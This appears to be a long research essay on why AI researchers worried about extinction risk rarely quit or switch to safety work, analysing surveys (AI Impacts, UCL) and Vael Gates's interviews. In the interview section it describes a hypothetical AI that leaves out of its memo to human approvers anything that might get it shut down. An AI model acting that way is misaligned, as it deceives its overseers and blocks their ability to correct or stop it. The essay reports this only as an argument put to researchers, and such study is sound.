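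Some researchers carry on because they think **science is worth doing for its own sake**. This explains their choice better than it justifies it, since a physicist can love a problem and still dread its uses. If curiosity is the motive, researchers should stay with their problem when funding moves elsewhere, and should prefer a university post with freedom to a company post without it. Curiosity is a poor explanation for leaving a university to work on a chatbot's sales features. It also doesn't explain why a researcher isn't curious about alignment, which has plenty of unsolved problems. People who enjoy training models often conclude that training models is the best way to make AI safe. One test of whether their enjoyment is shaping that conclusion is whether they would still work on safety if it involved no training.

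**The benefits outweigh the risk.** Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. If AGI that goes well ends death from disease and old age, and only people alive today count, then building it today at a 20% risk of extinction saves 80% of them on average. About 8% of them will die in the next ten years. Waiting that long and building it at a 10% risk saves 90% of the remaining 92%, or about 83%, so waiting is better. As a rule of thumb, each year of delay has to cut the risk by about one percentage point to be worth it.

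Even under those assumptions, which favour haste about as much as any could, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it would halve a 20% risk. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, at least if those generations are human. *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that the usual argument for delay depends less on utilitarian reasoning than on a preference for preserving the human species, because a utilitarian would also have to count the well-being of future AIs. Someone who accepts that objection can sincerely favour less delay.

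Either way, this reason does not excuse neglecting safety. The benefits depend on avoiding disaster, so anyone who cares about them should want more safety research and favour any delay that allows enough of it.

**AI will reduce other risks.** Goedecke says many worried researchers believe humanity can survive long term only with help from superintelligent AI. He also thinks the most plausible way for AI to kill everyone is an engineered disease, so an advance that helps vaccine designers may also help an attacker. Researchers who believe AI is needed for survival should be working on pandemics, nuclear security or something similar, and should have at least a rough idea of the size of those risks. If they put the risk from AI at 10% over a decade, AI would have to avert dangers of a similar size in that decade to justify their work, and few people think nuclear war or a natural pandemic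 has a 10% chance of ending humanity in ten years.

**AGI is worth it even if it causes extinction.** Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has imagined AIs killing us all and asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form" of intelligent life. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly fell out with Musk over much the same question. Krueger told the Canadian committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, and called this "an incredibly antisocial attitude". Another commenter on Eth's post said a "significant minority" of AI researchers think this way. When asked for a source, he pointed to Eth's examples and to accounts he had seen on Twitter, which isn't enough to support a claim about the field.

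People who hold this view should work on capabilities at full speed and feel no need to apologise. They are rare counterexamples to the first premise in its purest form, because they can be sincere about the danger and still not want to stop.

### Quitting and switching

Most of these replies address why worried researchers don't quit, which is the question in Eth's title. Whether they should change topic is a separate question, and the two can have different answers, as an invented example shows.

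Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 500 work on safety, and that all of them are equally productive. One worried capabilities researcher resigns and takes up gardening. She was 0.01% of the field, but there is a 90% chance that her employer finds somebody just as good, so on average her resignation removes only a tenth of that:

1/10,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001%

If progress is proportional to effort, that would delay a breakthrough due in ten years by about 53 minutes.

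If she joins the safety field instead, she adds 1/500, or 0.2%, to its effort, a proportional change 200 times as large. A factor of 20 comes from the safety field being smaller, and a factor of 10 comes from the replacement. Switching also gets her the 53 minutes, because she still leaves capabilities research.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of switching. Somebody else might have taken her safety job, and if the chance of that is also 90%, she adds only 0.02%. She may also be worse at safety work than at her old job, and nobody knows how to convert a percentage of effort into a percentage of risk. But leaving can also have a larger effect than in the example, because a few researchers are so good that no employer could replace them, and a resignation that makes the news can change what other people do. In any case, "someone else would do my job" is no reason to keep doing it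 when the alternative is more useful work.

Eth's reasons look quite different when the choice is between switching and staying.

| Reason | Does it count against quitting? | Does it count against switching to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Own work is harmless | Yes | No; harmless work can still give way to useful work |
| AGI is inevitable, better with them involved | Yes | Only if their capabilities work is itself what makes AGI go better |
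| AGI is far away | Yes, for now | Only if safety work done now won't carry over |
| Science for its own sake | Yes | Only if no safety problem interests them |
| Benefits outweigh the risk | Yes | No; the benefits depend on avoiding disaster |
| AI reduces other risks | Yes | Only if they work on those risks |
| Worth it even if it causes extinction | Yes | Yes |

A worried researcher who continues ordinary capabilities research therefore needs a more specific defence than "quitting wouldn't help". The Anthropic employee offers one by claiming that capabilities work at that particular company reduces the risk. Another would be that nobody can do useful safety work yet, which Andrew Ng once thought, although he was not worried about the risk himself.

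### Obstacles that don't require insincerity

Researchers with no good argument against switching may still stay in their field because they have too much to lose. Someone with ten years in computer vision has a reputation, collaborators and a feel for which ideas will work, and would lose much of that by starting again in alignment. Company staff may also give up what Yudkowsky and Soares describe as six-to-seven-figure salaries. If these losses hold people back, tenured professors should switch more often than doctoral students with the same views, since a professor keeps the job after two bad years. Tenure should make little difference if people stay because they don't believe the warnings.

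Funding can keep researchers from changing topics even when their own careers are safe. A grant pays for a particular project, and a professor who drops it may be unable to pay the students working on it. More money for safety should then produce more safety research, but it would do so even if nobody were worried, because unworried researchers also follow grants. A professor who moves to safety before the money arrives gives much better evidence of their beliefs.

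Another obstacle is finding a specific problem to work on. Reducing the risk of extinction is too broad a goal for a thesis. A student needs a question they can make progress on in a year, with some way to tell whether the answer is right, and for a long time there were few such questions in safety. If this is the main obstacle, researchers should start moving into safety work soon after someone publishes well-defined problems, even if their level of concern stays the same. Some researchers have described obstacles of this kind in interviews.

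Other people's calm can also keep a researcher from acting. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) is by a researcher who knew the arguments about power-seeking AI before the deep-learning boom began in 2012, but assumed that people in the field had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Someone who never checks that assumption will discount their own worry, and colleagues who see them carrying on as usual will take that as a reason to discount theirs. In that situation, if a few prominent people changed course, many others could follow.

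All of this makes a researcher's conduct weaker evidence of their beliefs, and a second invented example illustrates how much weaker. Suppose a critic thinks a researcher who voices concern is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 90% of sincere researchers stay with their old work because of the obstacles, and that 99% of insincere ones stay. If the researcher stays, the critic's estimate of the chance that they are sincere should fall from 50% to only about 48%. If the researcher switches, it should rise to about 91%. The critic can treat staying as stronger evidence of insincerity by assuming that sincere people nearly always switch, but that assumption repeats the first premise and needs evidence about what worried researchers do.

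## How many active researchers share the concern

Large surveys give very different figures for how many machine-learning researchers worry that AI could cause human extinction. The larger the share, the more surprising it would be if nearly all the worried researchers kept working as before. In a late-2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. In a mid-2024 survey by University College London (UCL), 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two teams contacted somewhat different groups of people, but most of the gap comes from the questions they asked.

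### Asking for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

Every participant got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants had to assume that it would be built, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each participant also got a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

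| What participants gave a probability for | Number who answered | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" overall impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| The same, because humans are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 51% |

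More people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The four-point gap may be partly due to chance, since the questions went to different people and groups of this size could plausibly differ that much. Mentioning lost control may also bring a particular story to mind, which makes extinction feel more likely.

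The medians exaggerate the difference. The median was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other three. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Two nearly identical sets of answers can therefore have medians of 5% and 10%.

Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which is compatible with putting the chance of disaster at 5%.

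AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods provides good evidence that the survey's median was not produced by people already worried about AI being keener to take part. Participants who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a quarter-hour survey because of it.

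Some of the survey's answers may have had little thought behind them. Its example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this." Estimates made up on the spot can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Those who saw example odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, so the worry doesn't seem to disappear on reflection, although worried people are also more likely to reflect on it.

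Fifty-eight percent of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only a minority of researchers were concerned, we would expect most to put the chance at roughly 0%. A shaky estimate of 5% is a poor forecast, but that matters little if the aim is only to find out what researchers think.

### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The complaint about hidden uncertainty and division is only partly fair, since the survey's answers were spread very widely and 64% of participants gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad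 outcomes. But the lack of room for other ways of thinking is a real limitation, because a person who would never have brought up extinction still has to put a number on it.

In June and July 2024, the UCL team surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. It asked them an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

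| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. For example, the team filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety rather than existential risk. The last five rows add up to 12%, which is the most that could reasonably count as worry about advanced AI. The true figure is probably lower, because some answers may be in more than one row and some people worried about "disempowerment" may have meant something milder.

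Karanam, a member of the team, went further than the data allow in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the headline's question with "Our survey suggests not". No single worry reached 11% of the written answers, so by the same reasoning AI researchers aren't concerned about bias or privacy either. Another question in the same survey shows that this is wrong. When the UCL team gave researchers a list of possible harms and let them choose several, they chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime most often. Hardly anyone had written about cybercrime as their one greatest worry, with fraud and security making up 0.9% and 1.2% of the written answers.

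Karanam's mistake resembles Etzioni's in 2016, when Etzioni asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive and concluded from their answers that they didn't see it as a threat. The UCL question covers only researchers' top concern, so the answers don't show what else they worry about.

### Why both answers can be honest

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and be certain that fake videos will distort the next election. If a survey asked for the probability of extinction, she would say 10%, but if it asked what worries her most, she would say fake videos, because they are already here and she has seen her relatives share them. Both answers would be honest, and she would count towards AI Impacts' 38% but not UCL's 3%.

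There is good evidence that many of AI Impacts' participants were like her. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of participants choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh when ranked by the share who chose "extreme". If the UCL team had asked the same participants its question, many would probably have mentioned misinformation and few would have mentioned extinction.

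The two surveys also categorize the risks differently. Most of the AI Impacts questions covered extinction from AI by any route, including a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. A researcher who gave a 10% chance of extinction, mostly because of terrorists, could reasonably tell UCL that malicious use was their greatest worry. But at least one respondent in that category was thinking of smaller harms, and wrote that they were worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about how people would use much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

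We can roughly connect the two results if we assume that both samples represent the same population, and that everyone who named existential risk would also have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Then about one in eleven of the researchers who give at least 10% (3.4 out of every 38) worry about existential risk more than anything else. Including everyone in the alignment category would raise this to about one in five.

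People don't normally worry in proportion to expected deaths. They worry about things that are happening now and things they can picture. Many people who accept that nuclear war could kill billions spend more time worrying about their mortgage. Researchers may worry more about fake videos than about a 10% chance of AI killing eight billion people for the same reason, even though that chance amounts to 800 million deaths on average and fake videos seem unlikely to do as much harm. Their greater worry about fake videos also fits Yudkowsky and Soares' suspicion that many people in the field don't fully believe the probabilities they give.

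Whether the minority claim is true therefore depends on what counts as agreeing with the warnings. If it means thinking that extinction or something equally bad is a real possibility, the claim is false for the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey. If it means worrying about extinction more than about anything else AI might do, the claim is true by a wide margin. The distinction also affects the conduct claim, because a critic who says that half the field fears extinction and carries on regardless is counting everyone who gave it at least a 10% chance. Most of those people worry more about something else AI might do, so it would be surprising if they had reorganised their careers around extinction.

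### The dispute over response rates

A low response rate raises the risk of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey have different views from people who don't. AI Impacts and the UCL team have argued over whose survey is more prone to it.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4% and compares it with 15% for its own. The two figures for the same survey differ because the teams are counting different things. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey. It reports this rate under a standard formula that also counts people who answer only part of a survey. The analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

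AI Impacts' 15% response rate is also inflated, though by less, because it excludes the 1,607 emails that bounced. Dividing by all emails sent makes the comparison fairer.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the results | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

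AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times UCL's in every row. Payment probably explains much of the gap. UCL paid nothing, while AI Impacts paid participants $50 each after a trial in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate.

AI Impacts also objects that UCL apparently threw out 20% of its completed surveys. UCL did keep only 4,260 of the 5,318 people who finished, but this was because O'Donovan and colleagues required a "yes" on the consent form. Another objection, that UCL chose its population in an unclear way, is weaker now that the 2026 paper explains the procedure. The team collected 43,325 papers from four AI-related categories, found 165,226 authors and invited a random selection of them.

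The UCL sample is broader than the AI Impacts sample, and that difference matters more than the exact response rate. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, and about 5% of participants said their job involved AI only slightly. AI Impacts wrote to people who had just published at a leading AI venue, nearly all of whom would count as ML researchers, so its sample is better for learning what ML researchers think.

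Non-response bias is very unlikely to have produced UCL's main result. If the people who worry most about extinction were only a third as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be about 10%, still a small minority.

### Who didn't answer AI Impacts

The possible error is much larger for the AI Impacts survey. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 6%, not the 38% found among respondents. If all of them would have, the share would be about 91%. Only evidence about the people who didn't respond can narrow that range.

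The survey team tried to stop opinions about AI from affecting who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but it also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out more. Of the people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so it is unlikely that many sceptics quit at the questions about extinction.

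Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded to their survey and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people in general. These large differences would distort the result only if the underrepresented groups had different opinions, and on this question they hardly did. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median chance of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among participants with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. The clearest exception was participants who had spent more than 20 years in their field, 48% of whom did.

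This check can't detect differences that don't appear on someone's web page, such as contempt for surveys about the distant future. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have put the chance below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, the true share would be about 35%. For it to be as low as 20%, nearly half of all invited researchers would have to be non-respondents who put the chance below 10%, with everyone else resembling the participants. That is possible, but nobody has found evidence of it.

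Some critics also distrust the survey because its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both fund work on AI risk. AI Impacts answers that such funding was easy to get, so it had little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. Neither point would reassure someone who thinks the organisers themselves wanted a high number. The published questions and anonymised answers are a better defence, because sceptics can reanalyse them.

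### Other surveys, and changes over time

Grace and colleagues summarise three of several smaller surveys that asked related questions. Baobao Zhang and others surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, Julian Michael and others surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors in 2023. Severin Field's 2025 survey, the one in which few experts had heard of instrumental convergence, also asked whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

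| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and others, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 invited | Probability of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI | Median 2% |
| Michael and others, 2022 | 327 from a target group of 6,323 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 professors | How optimistic are you about where we will end up with AI? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
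| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |

The gap between 36% and 78% may overstate how much opinions differ. Michael asked whether a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, while someone who thought a smaller disaster was unlikely but worth guarding against could agree with Field's statement. It is also easier to agree that researchers in general should be concerned than to say that you are. Field had only 111 participants, so even a perfectly random sample would leave an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way.

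Field's survey linked concern to familiarity with AI safety, and the larger surveys show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' participants gave higher probabilities if they had thought more about the subject. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. None of these surveys shows whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Testing that would require explaining the arguments to researchers who hadn't heard them and measuring whether they became more worried.

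AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many well-known researchers signed the extinction statement. The date by which participants gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The fall is surprising because Kaufman's interviews in 2017 had suggested that researchers were calm mainly because they thought advanced AI was far away.

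The fall may not be real. Only 559 people answered that question in 2022, and 27% of those who began the survey that year never finished it, so selective drop-out could have raised the earlier figure. Adding four venues in 2023 probably didn't cause the fall, because researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. But there is no sign that concern rose as quickly as the expected dates moved closer.

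Support for safety research rose. In 2016, 49% of AI Impacts' survey participants wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that a strong majority wanted this, though their respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Researchers can evidently want more safety research while having very little fear of extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making ML systems easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits, which many people would support for reasons unrelated to human survival.

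The newest published large survey to ask for probabilities is now three years old, and opinion could have changed a lot since then. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but in June 2026 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Slowing down

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked survey participants what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the participants, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one and 39% a faster one. In 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want the fastest possible development, even though they were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry.

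Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That would be a big change from the 35% of 2023, but the difference could also come from asking different people. A survey that mostly reached researchers interested in safety could have found the same majority in 2023. Without the sample size, response rate and exact wording, the figure is a reason to repeat the older questions, not evidence that researchers' views have changed. Similarly, the 1,171 frontier-company employees who signed Pacing the Frontier (2026) show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not what share of insiders they are.

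### Opinions and work

None of these answers measures what the respondents work on. Grace and colleagues asked which area of AI each participant had worked in longest, but they used the answer to estimate how fast that area was advancing. One answer given on one date can't show whether someone changed topic after becoming worried. The published data are anonymous, so nobody can compare the papers of respondents who gave 10% with those of respondents who gave zero.

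The most relevant survey questions came from Grace and colleagues, who asked about the problem Stuart Russell describes, that an AI may faithfully pursue a badly specified objective. In 2023, 54% of participants called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher with all three opinions could share the concern and still see no reason to drop their current project. Many of the 70% who wanted society to give safety research more priority may have wanted other people to do that research.

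## What 97 researchers did after hearing the argument

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, explained the argument for AI risk to 97 ML researchers and asked whether they would work on the problem. Gates emailed them months later, and of the 82 who replied, 12 said the conversation had led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had told Gates that they might be interested in working on alignment.

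### The interviews

Gates found 92 of the researchers among people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and chose the other five on recommendation. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about how AI researchers see the future of their field and didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted people who were already worried. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited replied, and thought this had skewed the sample towards sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money. Their median age was about 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only five were full or associate professors, so few had the job security that makes it easy to drop a project.

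In calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates put two arguments to them, both about an imaginary AI that runs a company.

The first was Russell's worry that very intelligent systems will be dangerous because their objectives won't exactly match what their designers intended. The company's owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but researchers don't yet know how to turn such wishes reliably into a mathematical objective.

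The second, which Gates called "instrumental incentives", was that such systems will have a reason to avoid being shut down. This is the self-preservation part of instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI needs human approval for its plans, and people decide by reading its one-page memo. If the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down, it can do better by leaving out of the memo anything that might make them refuse.

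For each argument, 55 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Forty never said so about the first argument and 36 never said so about the second, while the rest gave no usable answer. The figure of 55 is a high estimate of acceptance because it includes people who also called the argument invalid. At least 18 people did so with the first argument during the same conversation.

Many who rejected the first argument thought researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would give an AI such an objective, and that people or other AI systems would watch it. Seventeen researchers said misuse worried them more, which fits the large surveys.

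Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have more citations. Gates checked many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some probably arose by chance. Still, there is no sign that the arguments appealed mainly to weaker researchers.

### Who would work on alignment

Fifty-five people answered when Gates asked whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested with conditions, and 35 said no. The other four gave answers that fit none of these groups.

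Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Many of those who declined felt it wasn't their problem, because they had other priorities, interests or skills, or a job focused on something else. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Others felt too far from the forefront of the research to be a good fit.

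In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that many researchers understood the question more narrowly than intended, as whether they had enough freedom to add a project close to their current work. That would explain why they asked for concrete problems rather than more philosophy. It also fits the idea that worried researchers don't change topics because switching is hard and they don't know where to start. But a researcher who found the argument silly might also say "I have other priorities" to be polite, so we can't tell from these reasons how many of the 35 were held back by obstacles and how many weren't persuaded.

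Accepting the alignment argument seemed to make no difference to whether people wanted to work on it:

| View of the alignment argument | Gave a clear answer about working on it | Interested or already working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 37 | 12 (32%) |
| Did not accept it | 13 | 4 (31%) |

These figures look discouraging for anyone who hopes to change research agendas by persuading people, but the 31% for those who rejected the alignment argument is probably too high. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. As a result, there is a clear answer from two-thirds of those who accepted the alignment argument but from only 13 of the 40 who rejected it, and those 13 were probably among the more receptive. If none of the other 27 would have been interested, the true figure would be 10%. With only 13 people, chance alone could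 also move the figure by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Whether researchers expected advanced AI seemed to predict their interest better. All 13 interested researchers thought it would arrive eventually, and the three who already worked on alignment expected it within 50 years. Researchers who expected it later were less interested, much as Kaufman's interviews had suggested five years earlier. Selective questioning weakens this result too, since only five of the 21 researchers who ruled out advanced AI have a clear answer on record.

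### Five months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects and to request permission to publish their transcripts. The other 11 had already agreed to publication and didn't get the email. Of the 86, 82 replied, which leaves little room for non-response bias at this stage.

Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action in their work. So at least 30 people reported a change in their beliefs but no new action in their work. Gates didn't ask which way the beliefs had moved, so this doesn't quite match the pattern critics describe. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, and some of them may have come away less worried.

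The conduct claim is about people who agree with the warnings, so the most relevant group is the 47 who had accepted the alignment argument and replied to the email. Nine of them reported a new action, compared with three of the other 35 who replied. The pattern was reversed for the second argument, where five of the 46 who had accepted it reported a new action, compared with seven of the other 36. With numbers this small, both differences could easily be luck rather than an effect of being persuaded. Accepting either argument is also a much weaker position than worrying about AI risk, because somebody can think a badly specified objective is dangerous without thinking it could end humanity.

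The strangest result comes from comparing what people said about working on alignment with what they did afterwards.

| Answer in the interview | Replied to the email | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, with conditions | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on alignment | 2 | 0 |
| No | 28 | 7 |
| No clear answer, or not asked | 41 | 5 |

Suppose that the 11 interested researchers were each as likely to act as the whole group, a chance of 12 in 82. The probability that none of them would report an action is then:

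(1 − 12/82)¹¹ ≈ 18%

The chance of that is about one in six. If they had been as likely to act as the people who said no, the chance would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%, which looks much more like a real difference. But the 25% rate is uncertain because it comes from just seven people who acted. If seven of the 39 people in those two groups were going to act regardless of what they had said, the chance that all seven would come from the "no" group is about 8%. Gates compared the answers in dozens of ways, so a few differences this large were likely to appear by chance.

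The result also doesn't show that interested researchers never act. Even if 24% of them do, about one in twenty groups of 11 would contain nobody who does.

If the difference is real, ordinary factors could explain it. Some people in the "no" group misunderstood the question and said yes because they worked on the safety of present systems. A small change of direction would have been easy for them. Others who expressed interest on certain conditions may just have been polite to someone who was paying for their time. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates admits to not being very convinced that anyone in the interested group would act.

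It is also unclear what the 12 people did. A "yes" could mean starting a new research project or recommending a paper to a colleague. Some who answered "no" added comments about projects or decisions, so they at least seem to have taken the question to mean something substantial. Of the people who told Gates during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds, 19 later replied, and none of them reported a new action, as we would expect if the answers were meaningful.

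Nobody checked the answers against the researchers' later papers, and people may exaggerate the effect of a conversation to please a friendly interviewer. But five months is also far too short to see a change of research agenda. A PhD student who decided in March to switch topics after finishing a paper might still have been working on that paper in July.

There was no comparison group either, so the only evidence that the interview caused the 12 people's actions is their own judgement. Severin Field later turned common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into survey statements. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and measured their agreement with the statements before and after. One reading, a news article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a control. This design isolates the effect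 of an argument better, but the statements measure beliefs rather than what people work on.

Another weakness of the interview categories is that one person did most of the sorting and could see everything else a researcher had said while sorting each answer. Gates corrected some of the sorting but didn't check all of it. The replies to the email don't have this problem, and 83 of the transcripts are public, so somebody else could sort the answers in them again.

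All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment when Gates called, and nearly all of the 12 who took a new action had not. Few ML researchers today would be new to the idea, so the same conversation might affect them less. But some who declined in 2022 had asked for examples of the danger in existing systems, and an interviewer today could give many.

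### Attempts to move more researchers

Around the same time, a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, had similar conversations with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other PhD students. Most were open to the concern, and many asked how they could help. But even those who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute would "rarely change their actions", according to *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*. They knew that moving into safety might make it harder to publish and to be taken seriously. Many preferred to describe their existing topic in a way that sounded more like safety, which the student admitted doing too. Searching papers for safety terms may therefore overcount changes of agenda. This account rests on the student's impressions rather than measurements, and the student also knew of people who had gone into AI safety because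 of these talks.

The AI Safety Field Building Hub, which Gates set up in mid-2022, next tried a longer approach, sending ML researchers a five-hour survey built around readings on AI safety. Of the 28 who finished it, two were highly interested in alignment afterwards, six were "pretty interested", and two seemed aggravated. Gates thought the ratio was "not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding the project. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that readers wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk. The Hub didn't measure how many people went on to do alignment research, although Gates named this as the outcome that mattered.

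Gates then founded Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to bring experienced ML professionals into safety research through one-on-one calls. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 of them, for an average of 37 minutes each. On these calls, Arkose explained the risks, suggested safety research close to the person's own field, and pointed out jobs and grants. This was roughly what the interested researchers from 2022 had said they needed.

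Fifty-two percent of the people Arkose called gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone it spoke to. But so soon after the call, they could only predict what they would do, and some may have been planning to move into safety anyway. When 115 people had given feedback, the most common estimate, from 42 of them, was that the call had saved one to three months, according to Arkose's funding application. If all 42 were right and then worked on safety full time, they would add about seven years of research in total. That would be useful, but it has little to do with whether worried researchers change course. Only three people reported a "significant trajectory change".

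Many of the researchers were already moving toward AI safety before their calls. Arkose told a prospective donor that about 38% of the calls came from referrals and applications, mostly involving people who knew something about the subject. The rest came from cold emails to authors at leading ML conferences, nearly half of whom had no prior knowledge of AI safety. They would be the most informative group to follow, but they were unusual, since only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded.

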